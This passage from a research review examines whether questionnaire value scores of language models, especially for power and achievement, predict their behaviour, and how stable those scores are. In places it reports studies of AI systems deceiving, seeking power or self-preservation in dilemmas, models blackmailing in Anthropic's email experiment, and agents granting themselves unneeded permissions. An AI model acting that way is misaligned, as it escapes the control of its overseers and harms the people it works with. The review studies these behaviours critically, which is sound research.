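Suppose one query has two power replies, with log probabilities of −180 and −200, and another query has one reply at −150. The first query averages −190 and the second is −150, so the power score is the average of the two, −170. Scores closer to zero mean more probable replies.

Each method ranks the ten values for each model. The rankings from the two questionnaires correlated at 0.74 on average. The ranking from the replies correlated at only 0.31 with the PVQ-40 and 0.28 with the PVQ-21. Some agreement between the questionnaires is expected, since the PVQ-21 is a short form of the PVQ-40, but the gap between their correlation and the other two is large and was significant across the eight models (p = 0.004).

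The table shows where power and achievement ranked, from 1 (highest) to 10, in Song and colleagues' published scores. An equals sign marks a tie.

| Model | Power, PVQ-40 | Power, replies | Achievement, PVQ-40 | Achievement, replies | Correlation of the two rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 10 | 4 | 6 | 5= | 0.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 10 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 0.26 |
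| GPT-OSS 120B | 7= | 3 | 9 | 4 | 0.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10 | 8 | 6= | 7 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 10 | 3 | 1= | 5 | −0.08 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 10 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 0.52 |

Power ranked higher in the replies than in the PVQ-40 for all eight models, and hedonism ranked lower. Power was already last in the PVQ-40 for seven models, so its rank could hardly have fallen. Its average rank in the replies was 5.9, compared with 5.5 for a random order. The replies therefore lack the firm rejection of power found in the questionnaires, but they don't suggest that models favour it. Achievement rose in five models and fell in three.

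Benevolence held up much better. It ranked first in the replies for seven models and second for GPT-OSS 120B.

### How far to trust the reply scores

Longer replies are less probable because each extra token multiplies the reply's probability by a number below one. If a typical token has a log probability of −1, an extra 40 tokens lower a reply's score by 40 points. In Qwen 2.5 72B, only 43 points separate the first-ranked value from the last. When Song and colleagues repeated the analysis using the average per token, agreement with the questionnaires fell further, to −0.04 for the PVQ-40 and −0.16 for the PVQ-21. Length therefore doesn't explain why the methods disagree. It could still affect how a single value ranks, and the finding that power rises comes from the summed scores, which are not adjusted for length.

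The formula also doesn't compare a reply with the other replies to the same query. Power labels occur in 45 of the 104 queries and self-direction labels in only nine, so the two scores come from largely different conversations. If the replies labelled with some value are long or oddly phrased, every model will give that value a low score. This may be why hedonism ranked eighth or lower in all eight models. Subtracting the average of the five replies to each query would largely fix this.

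A further objection is that GPT-4o, rather than the models themselves, wrote these replies. To check whether the replies were plausible for each model, the researchers had the model write ten replies of its own to every query and ranked all fifteen by probability. The best of the five fixed replies had a median rank of 4, but the models differed a lot. For both Gemma models the median was 11, the lowest possible rank for the best of five replies among fifteen. This means that for at least half of the queries, all ten of the model's own replies were more probable than any of the fixed ones. The scores for the Gemma models therefore compare replies that they would hardly ever give.

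Some of the value labels probably arose by chance, which would also lower the agreement. The best evidence for the labels comes from the people who originally rated the replies, 559 of whom had also left usable questionnaire records. Song and colleagues derived the labels from four fifths of these 559 people and tested the labels on the remaining fifth, repeating this for each fifth in turn. People gave higher ratings to replies whose labels matched their own PVQ-21 profile (p = 0.001), although the partial correlation was only 0.060. A single rating depends on many things besides values, so this correlation can't be compared with the 0.31 for models.

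In a second, more informative check on the same people, the researchers averaged the ratings of those who had played no part in choosing the labels. A reply's value label explained 8.4 per cent of the variation in these averages, compared with 2.3 per cent expected by chance. It explained 2.2 per cent of the variation in the models' probabilities. The labels therefore carry some information about what people identify with, but the models' probabilities don't follow them.

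The method also needs the probability a model assigns to a text that someone else wrote. Companies often don't provide this for their proprietary models, so Song and colleagues could test only open models. The larger commercial assistants might behave differently.

### Whether models recognise what an item measures

On the PVQ-40, the models gave similar answers to portraits of the same value. The value a portrait described explained 53 per cent of the variation in a model's item scores, compared with 23 per cent expected by chance. This consistency could reflect real priorities, as psychologists would usually infer, but a model could also produce it by working out what each portrait is about and answering accordingly.

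Song and colleagues tested this by showing seven of the models an item and the definition of a value, and asking whether the item measured that value. They scored the answers with F1, which is 1 when a model finds every correct match and makes no false ones. The average F1 was 0.69 for the PVQ-40 and 0.72 for the PVQ-21. For the everyday replies it was 0.09, close to chance.

Power was among the hardest values for models to recognise, with scores between 0.40 and 0.60 on the PVQ-40, while achievement scored above 0.88 in six of the seven models. Yet power received the lowest ratings almost everywhere. A model can rate a portrait low without identifying it as "power", because wanting to give orders looks unattractive. For power, a preference for respectable answers may affect ratings more than the ability to name the value, which the recognition test measures.

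The researchers then rewrote all 40 portraits to make the values less obvious. For example, the person who likes to be the leader became someone who names a restaurant when the group can't settle on one and who tends to end up chairing committees. The share of variation explained by the value fell from 53 to 43 per cent, but it fell in only five of the eight models, and the change was not quite significant (p = 0.078). Rewriting a personality questionnaire in the same way lowered the equivalent share from 49 to 24 per cent (p = 0.004).

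The rewritten portraits were still fairly transparent, since the models' recognition score fell only from 0.70 to 0.63. Even so, agreement between the questionnaire and the replies rose from 0.31 to 0.42. This is consistent with obvious wording having distorted the original answers, but such a small rise in eight models is weak evidence.

In another experiment, Song and colleagues gave seven of the models a persona, such as a man, an 80-year-old or a person with left-wing views. They compared how each persona changed the value profile with how that group differs from others in the European Social Survey. They measured the match with cosine similarity, which is 1 if the change and the group difference point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

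| Persona | PVQ-40 | PVQ-21 | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Male | 0.68 | 0.42 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| No university education | 0.53 | 0.71 | −0.40 |
| University education | 0.10 | −0.42 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.47 | −0.03 |

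With young and old personas, the models' questionnaire answers clearly shifted in the same direction as those of young and old people, but too far. Relative to the spread of each profile, the shifts were more than three times as large as the real differences between the groups. The personas also changed the reply probabilities, but not in the direction of the human groups. This fits the suspicion that questionnaire answers draw on knowledge about people. The test of the replies is rather harsh, however, because all five candidates are in GPT-4o's style, and an 80-year-old might not write any of them.

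### Self-descriptions and written answers

Questionnaires written for humans may measure the wrong things in models. Contreras examined this with the 300 items he had written about chatbot behaviour. He kept 100 of the 240 items that are answered with a rating, and these formed five scales: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness (caution and refusal of ambiguous requests) and verbosity. The scales looked excellent by the usual standards, each with an alpha of at least 0.93.

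He then wrote 20 ordinary prompts that gave models a chance to show these tendencies and collected five answers to each from all 25 models, for a total of 2,500. Three language models rated all the answers, and a panel of 151 people rated a sample of 300.

Across the 25 models, the self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at 0.09 on average, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The human ratings correlated at 0.51 with those of the language-model judges, so they weren't just noise. People agreed with one another most about guardedness, but their ratings of it correlated at −0.14 with the models' self-descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

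Verbosity was a partial exception at 0.40, although its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Models' self-descriptions of verbosity barely predicted how many words they wrote (0.12), and seem to have reflected an impression of unrequested extras more than length.

On responsiveness, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language-model judges but at only 0.18 with ratings by people. A team that checked its questionnaire only against a language model would have concluded that the questionnaire worked. Contreras treats the difference between judges as suggestive because it was barely significant (p = 0.042) and he did not correct for multiple tests.

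He asked whether models that describe themselves as more cautious than others really are more cautious, whereas the question about reply probabilities concerned the order of ten values within one model. A questionnaire could predict one well and the other badly, but so far neither result is encouraging. His scales don't cover power or achievement, and he used only four prompts for each scale.

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, used tests of more harmful attitudes. They gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral concerns, and set 16 of them related tasks that a user might plausibly bring to a chatbot:

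- For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for 48 invented candidates, half of them women, and the researchers counted stereotyped words.
- For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods in ten American cities to users who said they were white or Black, and the researchers compared how prosperous the neighbourhoods were.
- For morality, the models gave advice on 227 dilemmas about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

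Models' scores on the different questionnaires correlated with each other much as people's do. Models that scored higher on sexism, for example, also tended to score higher on racism, with a correlation of 0.47. But none of the questionnaires predicted behaviour on the corresponding task. For all the moral concerns, the correlations between score and behaviour were negative or weakly positive. For sexism and racism they were negative, so models that gave less sexist or racist answers tended to behave worse.

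Differences in ability could explain the negative correlation in the racism result, even if the attitude and the conduct are unconnected. Large models have probably learned which answers to a racism test are acceptable, and they have also learned which neighbourhoods are rich and who lives there. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap in neighbourhood prosperity between white and Black users rose with model size, from 0.86 to 1.83, 2.66 and 3.21 on the researchers' index. The tiny Gemma 3 1B had a gap of only 0.01, perhaps because it had learned too little about the cities to discriminate.

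The measure of sexism in the letters is weaker. The list of "communal" words, which the researchers treat as stereotypically female, includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Because "her" is the female equivalent of both "him" and "his", a letter about a woman would contain more "communal" words than the same letter about a man. All the models scored between 1.42 and 1.75, where 1 means no stereotyping, and pronouns account for part of the excess above 1. The ranking of the models is also uncertain because their scores are so close.

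With 16 models, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.5 in either direction to be statistically significant. The study is good evidence that a respectable test score doesn't guarantee respectable conduct, but weaker evidence that models with better scores behave worse.

### Choices between described actions

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested models on 56 values from Schwartz's list in 132 settings, each combining one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics, such as health or politics. For each value in each setting, they generated one action that expresses the value and one that rejects it, 14,784 actions in all. They first asked the models how far they agreed with the value in that setting. In a separate prompt, they asked the models to choose between the two actions.

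In one case, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with social power as a value in the context of health in Nigeria, but then chose the action that expressed it. One such action in the dataset is deciding which health care provider one's family visits and making sure everyone complies. Someone could easily do this out of worry, so choosing it isn't clear evidence of valuing power. The action also describes a human life, as the PVQ portraits do.

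The main result, an F1 score for the match between attitudes and choices, averaged 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini, the best model, and 0.179 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These scores make the models look less consistent than they were. GPT-4o-mini's attitude and choice conflicted in only 1,144 of 7,392 cases, or 15.5 per cent. F1 is much lower because Shen and colleagues coded disagreement with a value as 1 and agreement as 0, and F1 in its usual form ignores cases where both answers are 0. It therefore leaves out the many cases where the model endorsed a value and then chose the matching action.

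For power, the low F1 score is still the more relevant figure. Models usually reject power, and F1 measures how well rejecting a value in words matches rejecting it in choices. A model could match well overall because it endorsed kindness and acted kindly in thousands of cases, yet still be unreliable when it says it rejects power.

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, inferred models' priorities from their choices instead. In each dilemma in their dataset, AIRiskDilemmas, a model takes the role of an AI system that has to choose between two actions. In one, the system discovers that another AI has been faking its test results, but shutting that AI down would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and marked which of 16 values each action supports. The values come mainly from principles that Anthropic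 and OpenAI have published, and they don't include power in Schwartz's sense.

The researchers treat each choice as a match between values and calculate Elo ratings, as in chess. If values $a$ and $b$ have ratings $R_a$ and $R_b$, then on the usual scale $a$ should win with probability

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_b - R_a)/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64 per cent of the time. After 3,000 dilemmas, the ratings give an order of priorities for each model.

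Chiu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values mattered more, then compared these stated rankings with the rankings inferred from the models' choices. The correlation was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. With 16 values, neither figure is distinguishable from zero, so the rankings look unrelated rather than opposed. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked, but first in their choices.

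The priorities inferred from dilemmas were also somewhat more consistent than those the models gave when asked directly. For Claude, agreement was 0.762 between rankings from five different contexts and 0.550 between rankings from five ways of asking directly. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.692 and 0.629. The two measures aren't quite comparable, because the dilemmas varied in subject and the direct questions varied in wording.

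A model's choices are also imperfect evidence of its priorities. Each action differs from its alternative in many ways, and the value label may miss the difference that decided the choice. If the option that protects privacy is usually also the one where the system does nothing, a cautious model will appear to care about privacy. People who checked 150 of the dilemmas rated how well a value fitted its action at 4.25 out of 5 on average, which supports the labels but shows only that the value was a possible reason for the choice.

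The models did differ on some values. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 ranked care among their top three, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked it 10th and 11th. In a dilemma about a student whose essay hinted at trouble at home, only Gemini and DeepSeek reported their concern to a human. *Value Portrait* and the PVQ tend to give all assistants the same kindly profile, and forcing a choice between two good things separates them better.

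*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) applied the same idea on a much larger scale, testing 12 leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios that set values against each other. A model spec, or specification, is a developer's document describing how its models should behave. Model families differed systematically in which values they prioritized, even though the companies train for similar aims.

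### Whether priorities forecast risky conduct

Chiu and colleagues hoped that a model's priorities could give early warning of danger. Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore also marked whether each action involved one of seven risky behaviours, including deception, self-preservation and power-seeking. For each pair of value and behaviour, they calculated the relative risk:

$$RR_{ij} = \frac{P(\text{risk } i \mid \text{value } j \text{ supports the chosen action})}{P(\text{risk } i \mid \text{value } j \text{ does not support it})}$$

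If 30 per cent of the choices supported by a given value involved power-seeking, compared with 15 per cent of other choices, the relative risk would be 2. The researchers report that many values predict risky behaviour in this sense, including harmless-sounding ones such as care.

This is limited evidence that value priorities predict risky behaviour, because the same model assigned both the value label and the risk label to each action. If Claude tended to write dilemmas in which an AI takes control to protect someone, protective values would be associated with power-seeking in every model's choices, and the relative risk would reflect the dilemmas as much as the models. To show that priorities predict conduct, researchers would have to measure priorities in one set of dilemmas and risky behaviour in another.

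Chiu and colleagues found that the value priorities they measured also predicted behaviour on HarmBench, a separate benchmark of harmful requests. This is better evidence, since HarmBench played no part in measuring the priorities. But HarmBench tests whether a model helps a user do harm, and a model could do that every time without seeking control for itself or exceeding its permissions.

When power-seeking is the concern, it may be simpler to count risky choices directly. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) does this with the full set of 10,399 dilemmas. It keeps value labels separate from risk labels and reports how often a model picks a risky action when at least one option is risky. If both options are risky, the model can't avoid adding to the score. The score also combines power-seeking with deception, privacy violations and other faults, so a high score alone doesn't mean that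 a model seeks power.

In the stress tests, the 12 models violated specifications 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios where they disagreed strongly as in other scenarios. A developer can use such disagreement to find situations that its rules handle badly, but not to predict which model will misbehave.

### How strong a link to expect

In people, Bardi and Schwartz found only a moderate link between value scores and everyday behaviour for power, and marginal links for achievement and benevolence. None of the figures for models can be compared directly with theirs. Psychologists correlate one value with the behaviour that expresses it, across many people, whereas Song and colleagues got their 0.31 by comparing the order of ten values within each model. Contreras used a design closer to the human one, but with only 25 models. If the true correlation were 0.3, a sample of that size would typically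 give anything from about −0.1 to 0.6. Most of his five scales, taken singly, are therefore compatible with a modest link, but the average over all five rules one out because its upper limit is 0.18.

Value scores may also correlate only weakly with behaviour among assistants, even if values do affect what assistants do. Training pushes all commercial assistants towards similar behaviour, much as social norms do with people. If they all answer politely and helpfully, their behaviour will vary too little to correlate strongly with their value scores.

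That explanation doesn't account for every result. Jung and colleagues cite research in which people who gave more sexist answers on the sexism questionnaire also evaluated female job applicants worse. The models' housing recommendations varied enough to show a link with their questionnaire scores, but it ran in the opposite direction from the one expected. The models' self-descriptions also failed to predict how guarded they were, although human raters could see clear differences between them.

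### Actions taken with tools

Choosing between two described actions is much easier than taking either of them. A dilemma sets out the options and the stakes, so the model only has to choose. An agent with access to a company's files has to notice on its own that it could give its account more permissions, work out how, and carry out several steps, any of which might fail. It might also give itself permissions because the next step of its task required them, without considering whether it should, and even a sincere answer to a dilemma would not predict that.

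Written answers are closer to ordinary use because the model has to supply the content. But a biased reference letter or advice to a worried employee is still text for someone else to act on, so it provides little evidence about whether a model would take control that nobody had offered.

Anthropic's blackmail experiment recorded what models wrote and sent when they had access to email. It did not measure their Schwartz values, so it can't show whether models with lower power scores blackmailed less. To answer that, researchers would need to measure value scores and tool use in the same models, with enough variation in both to detect a relationship.

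Testing whether value scores predict behaviour takes many runs when the behaviour is rare. If one model takes permissions it doesn't need in 1 task out of 1,000 and another does so in 3 out of 1,000, researchers would need roughly 8,000 runs of each model to have a good chance of telling them apart. Only then could they test whether the models' power scores had predicted the difference.

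## How far value scores move with wording, context and reasoning

A value score can help predict a model's behaviour only if it stays roughly the same from one conversation to the next. Small changes to a questionnaire, such as reversing the answer options, shift some models' answers. Researchers have also kept the questions the same but added an earlier chat about chess, a description of a difficult situation, a request to reason before answering, or an instruction to value power.

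### Two kinds of stability

Profile stability is how far one respondent keeps the same order of values across occasions or contexts. Suppose an assistant fills in the PVQ after a chat about poetry and ranks benevolence first, then self-direction, achievement and power. After a chat about chess, it puts self-direction ahead of benevolence and leaves the other two where they were. A rank correlation turns this into a number:

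$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of places value $i$ has moved, and $n$ is the number of values. Two of the four values have moved one place each, so $\rho$ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

Rank-order stability compares several respondents on a single value. Suppose a model plays three Tolkien characters. After the poetry chat, Sauron scores highest on power, followed by Boromir, then Frodo. If Boromir overtakes Sauron after the chess chat, the same formula gives 1 − 12/24 = 0.5, where $n$ is now the number of characters.

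A model can have high profile stability but low rank-order stability. If all the characters answer like the same polite assistant, each will keep much the same order of values from chat to chat, so profile stability will be high. The small differences between the characters will be mostly chance, so rank-order stability will be close to zero.

For a score from the default assistant, profile stability matters most because there is only one respondent. A claim that one persona values power more than another requires rank-order stability.

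### After a chat about something else

Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, measured both kinds of stability in 21 models from six families, including GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral. The models are all old now, but the method is still good.

A second copy of each model played a human user. The researchers wrote the user's opening message, which asked for a joke, a poem, a grammar check or the significance of the Battle of Hastings, or made the first move in a game of chess. After the two copies exchanged three messages, the user posed items from the PVQ-40, each one separately after the same chat. The researchers correlated the results for each pair of topics and averaged the correlations.

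Kovač and colleagues measured profile stability without a persona. For rank-order stability, they had the models play 60 Tolkien characters and 50 real people, such as Marilyn Monroe and Nelson Mandela. The table shows two of the most stable models, with human figures for comparison that they took from earlier studies.

| Respondent | Profile stability | Rank-order stability |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.84 | 0.43 (Tolkien), 0.50 (real people) |
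| Qwen 72B | 0.73 | 0.24 (Tolkien), 0.46 (real people) |
| People, from age 10 to 12 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| People, from age 20 to 28 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

The comparison favours the models, because a few messages about chess should change values much less than eight years of early adulthood. Mixtral's 0.84 therefore doesn't show that it is as stable as a person. The rank-order figures are more informative, because every model scored below people despite this advantage. Many models also had low profile stability, including the chat version of Llama 2 70B at 0.47 and its base version at 0.17. Every instruction-tuned model had a more stable profile than its base version.

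Even the highest average correlation, 0.84, doesn't guarantee that power stays near the bottom of the ranking. If power rose from tenth place to fifth and the other nine values kept their order, the correlation between the two rankings would still be 0.82. Researchers who care about power should report its rank in each context as well as the average correlation.

Longer conversations made the personas less distinct. When Mixtral played the Tolkien characters, rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after three messages to about 0.16 after 43. Profile stability didn't fall, and a further analysis confirmed that the characters had drifted towards a similar profile. Kovač and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning causes this, because it trains models to sound like an assistant. A researcher who tests a model straight after giving it a power-loving persona may therefore overstate how long the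 effect lasts.

In another test with 14 topics, average rank-order stability was 0.33 for Mixtral and 0.22 for a smaller Mistral model. Stability tended to be lower for topics with longer opening messages. The newer of the two GPT-3.5 versions was slightly but consistently less stable than the older. Kovač and colleagues suggest that safety training made the newer version worse at playing villains and more inclined to agree with the user.

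In another test, the Tolkien characters could give a beggar up to ten coins. In the more stable models, characters with high benevolence or universalism scores gave more, and those with high power or achievement scores gave less, as expected. But even Mixtral's correlation between benevolence and giving was below 0.3. The donations also depended on the earlier chat, with a rank-order stability of 0.31 at best. When the characters had to decide whether to steal a lost bag, the highest stability was 0.16.

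### Newer models and other languages

Two studies tested how well newer models keep up a persona, though they measured psychiatric symptoms rather than values. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude played patients and filled in a symptom questionnaire. For five of the six models, scores varied by an average of 2 to 4 per cent between separate conversations. But during a neutral nine-exchange conversation, symptom scores drifted upwards in four of the five models tested. *Stable Personas* (2026) had models play people with different levels of ADHD and found that the models' self-reports hardly changed between turn 6 and turn 18.

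These results suggest that newer models give very consistent answers when the prompt is the same. A stable value score also has to hold when the subject changes. We can't compare the drift with Mixtral's fall from 0.42 to 0.16, because Mixtral's figures measure how well the order of scores is preserved, and that order stays the same if every simulated patient's score rises by the same amount.

People's value scores also move a little. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) gave the PVQ-RR to 200 people and reports that conversations with language models temporarily shifted their priorities towards a personal focus. But these people had been discussing dilemmas, which gives people more reason to reconsider their priorities than discussing a chess opening does.

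Kovač and colleagues asked everything in English, so their figures don't show whether a model's profile would stay the same in another language. There is reason to doubt it, because models gave somewhat different answers to workplace questionnaires in Lithuanian and English, and Claude's replies to users differ in warmth and rigour between languages.

### Situations that put pressure on the answer

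A much larger study of context, *Do LLMs Have Values?*, appeared in September 2026 as a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll that covers subjects such as religion, politics and the economy. They asked each question 625 times, each time after a different description of a situation, which makes about 150,000 queries per model. The descriptions combine four kinds of pressure (economic pressure, social norms, risk in the community, and position in a hierarchy), each at five strengths, which gives 5⁴ = 625 combinations.

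These questions don't come from Schwartz's questionnaires, so the researchers had to convert the answers into scores for his ten values. Five language models labelled each question with the values it seemed to involve, and the majority decided. The researchers then put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1. As their appendix describes it, the score for value $k$ is the average over the set $Q_k$ of questions with that label:

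$$v_k = \frac{1}{|Q_k|} \sum_{q \in Q_k} s_q$$

They converted the answers of about 95,000 human respondents in the same way.

To describe the effect of pressure, they fitted a curve to the size of the shift in each value:

$$\text{shift} = |\chi|\,p - \gamma p^2$$

Here $p$ is the strength of the pressure from 0 to 1, $\chi$ is how strongly the value responds to mild pressure, and $\gamma$ is how quickly the response levels off. For example, if $\chi$ is 0.4 and $\gamma$ is 0.2, the score moves by 0.09 at a pressure of 0.25 and by 0.20 at maximum pressure.

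Social norms significantly affected scores for eight of the ten values, and hierarchy affected six. Power, stimulation and hedonism scores changed the most overall, while universalism and benevolence scores hardly changed. Under strong pressure, scores for achievement, hedonism and stimulation fell markedly.

If the conversion is sound, a model's power score depends more on the situation than its benevolence score does. However, these situations are relevant to the questions, unlike a chess opening. The prompts describe someone in a particular position, and a person at the bottom of a strict hierarchy may well answer questions about authority differently from someone at the top. A model that changes its answers accordingly could just be playing the role well.

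### Reasoning before answering

Zhang and colleagues also compared models' direct answers with their answers after the instruction "Let's think step by step". On average, reasoning raised hedonism by 0.056 and achievement by 0.047, and lowered power by 0.014. Multiplying by five converts these changes roughly to the PVQ's six-point scale, where achievement would rise by about a quarter of a point and power would fall by less than a tenth. Larger shifts in individual models could cancel out in these averages if they went in opposite directions.

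The researchers conclude that reasoning pushes models towards self-enhancement and conservation. Among the self-enhancement values, this conclusion fits achievement and hedonism but not power, which fell slightly.

Reasoning also made models somewhat less sensitive to their situation. The overall size of the sensitivities fell from 1.58 to 1.39, or by 12 per cent (the paper reports 8 per cent). Sensitivity to economic, normative and hierarchical pressure fell by 10 to 14 per cent, while sensitivity to risk rose by 13 per cent.

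The figures for Qwen and Llama models in the paper's appendix don't support the claim that reasoning moves instruction-tuned models consistently towards human answers but moves base models in less predictable directions. The five largest changes in direction, from 35 to 87 degrees, were all in instruction-tuned models, and no base model's direction changed by more than 20 degrees.

Many current models reason before they answer even when they aren't prompted to. A study that compares a new model with an older one may therefore be comparing reasoned answers with direct ones, and should report which kind each model gave.

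### Which interventions move which values

Zhang and colleagues next tried to change each value in two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using prompts, step-by-step reasoning and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). For each value, they recommend the least resource-intensive method that moves the score by at least as much as national populations typically differ. If none of the methods does, they recommend further pre-training, the resource-intensive stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The table shows six of the ten values.

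| Value | Llama: shift from prompt | Llama: shift from fine-tuning | Llama: recommended | Qwen: shift from prompt | Qwen: shift from fine-tuning | Qwen: recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.165 | 0.835 | Fine-tuning | 0.330 | 0.835 | Fine-tuning |
| Achievement | 0.568 | 0.890 | Prompt | 0.653 | 0.417 | Prompt |
| Benevolence | 0.600 | 0.763 | Prompt | 0.522 | 0.620 | Prompt |
| Universalism | 0.240 | 0.390 | Reasoning | 0.296 | 0.264 | Prompt |
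| Conformity | 0.263 | 0.336 | Prompt | 0.275 | 0.169 | Prompt |
| Tradition | 0.203 | 0.551 | Fine-tuning | 0.192 | 0.227 | Pre-training |

Zhang and colleagues call power "deeply rooted" in these two models and say that trying to change such values with prompts is futile. This is puzzling, because power was one of the values that situational pressure moved most.

Prompts can also shift power scores, at least for Qwen. A prompt moved Qwen's power score by 0.330 and its conformity score by only 0.275, yet the paper recommends a prompt for conformity and fine-tuning for power. According to a note to the table, a value is assigned to fine-tuning when training moves it much further than a prompt does, so power can be assigned to fine-tuning even if prompts also have an effect. The recommendation is somewhat better supported for Llama, where a prompt moved power by only 0.165.

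Two further results show that prompts can change power scores. A targeted prompt raised Qwen's score from 0.44 to 0.85. When the researchers checked their recommendations on a second dataset, a prompt was enough to change the power score by 0.335 in Llama and 0.330 in Qwen.

On this second dataset, the framework recommended the cheapest working method in 14 of 20 cases (70 per cent). Always recommending a prompt would have been right in 17 of the 20 (85 per cent), because a prompt was enough in those cases.

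The shifts in the power score are 0.165, 0.330, 0.335, 0.495, 0.500 and 0.835, all close to multiples of one sixth. We would expect this if the score in this experiment came from two questions with four possible answers each, because moving one answer by one step would then change the score by about 0.165. If so, the experiment shows how two survey answers respond to prompts and training, which is weak evidence that a value is deeply rooted.

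### Whether the models have intrinsic values

Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models have an intrinsic value system. They describe each model as having a stable core of values that context can influence but not displace, and they call the formation of this core "value crystallization".

The first evidence comes from a task that has little to do with values. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 guessed five times which emoji belonged with each tweet, at a temperature of 0.2. For more than half of the tweets, the five answers weren't all the same. Consistency exceeded accuracy by 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3, on a scale where giving the same wrong answer every time would produce a gap of 1. The researchers see this gap as a sign that models are drawn to particular stances and resist correction. But a model that repeatedly picks the wrong emoji has misjudged the tweet, which it can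 do without favoring one goal over another.

Models' scores cluster together, away from those of human groups. Zhang and colleagues treat each set of ten scores as a point in space and measure the distances between points. The average distance between people was 0.527, while eight of the 12 commercial models in the main table were between 0.9 and 1.2 from the human average. Most models were also farther from the closest country than any two countries were from each other.

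A shared habit of answering could produce the same gap. The formula doesn't centre the scores, so a model that prefers positive answers will score higher than people on every value. If it scored 0.3 higher on all ten, its distance from the human average would be

$$\sqrt{10 \times 0.3^2} \approx 0.95$$

which is almost exactly GPT-4o's distance of 0.952. The researchers found that about 92 per cent of the gap between models and human groups comes from a difference in average scores rather than in spread. A general lean towards positive answers would have this effect, and so would a real difference in values. Centring the scores would be an easy way to find out how much of the gap remains.

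The tightness of the clusters is also weak evidence. Eleven of the 21 models varied less than the people of any country, but this compares one respondent in many situations with many different people. One person answering the survey in 625 imagined situations might also vary less than a whole country does.

Most of the commercial models had a spread below 0.25, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were less tightly clustered, with spreads of 0.453 and 0.480. Zhang and colleagues measured this spread on a two-dimensional map made with UMAP, a method that is good at keeping similar points together but can distort distances. They used the same kind of map to find that successive GPT, Qwen and Llama models became more concentrated.

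Training assistants to be positive, tolerant and open to new ideas would produce a cluster even if it gave the models no priorities of their own. Zhang and colleagues attribute the clustering partly to such training. They define a model's values as a stable preference structure that shows in its judgements across contexts, and a consistent policy for answering surveys might satisfy that definition. Their data support the claim that models answer in regular and partly predictable ways, but don't show that the same priorities would guide a model that had something to gain or lose.

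### Whether the survey measures Schwartz's power

Power ranks second in Zhang and colleagues' human baseline, after universalism. In Schwartz and Bardi's representative samples it came last, as it does in nearly every human group that has taken Schwartz's questionnaires. The World Values Survey also covers general populations in many countries, so a real difference between the respondents is unlikely to explain the gap. The converted score probably measures something other than power as Schwartz defines it.

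Mislabelled questions may be part of the problem. All five labelling models said a question about the importance of friends measures stimulation and conformity, though it fits benevolence better. Language models are also known to mistake security for power, so they could easily have labelled questions about order or strong institutions as power questions.

Averaging could also raise power's score. A value ranks high if people readily agree with the questions that carry its label, whatever their priorities. Schwartz's questionnaires reduce this problem by using items written for each value and tested on people. To check the conversion, researchers could give the 242 questions and the PVQ to the same people and see whether the two power scores correlate.

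Until someone does this, the paper's most alarming comparison deserves little weight. Nine of the 12 commercial models are closest to a human group that Zhang and colleagues call the "Dynamic Challenger", which scores high on stimulation (0.85), power (0.69) and self-direction (0.65). The appendix describes these models as resembling a minority with an extreme power orientation. But only one of the 22 models in the main table, Tencent's small Hunyuan 7B, has power among its three highest values. Stimulation is in the top three for 15 of them, so it probably accounts for much of the resemblance.

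Achievement is in the top three for 11 of the 22 models, including both Claude models, though its scores were low on the PVQ-RR and in *Value Portrait*. The studies tested different models, but the conversion may again be measuring something else, such as approval of hard work. The finding that power is unusually sensitive to context depends on the same labels, so it is better evidence about these survey questions than about PVQ power scores.

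### Asking a model to hold a value

Explicit instructions can change a model's profile in a much more orderly way. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) told seven openly available models, including Llama 3 70B, Qwen3 235B and GPT-OSS 120B, to imagine being a person who greatly values one of Schwartz's ten values. Each prompt included a short description of the value, which for power mentions status, prestige and control over people and resources.

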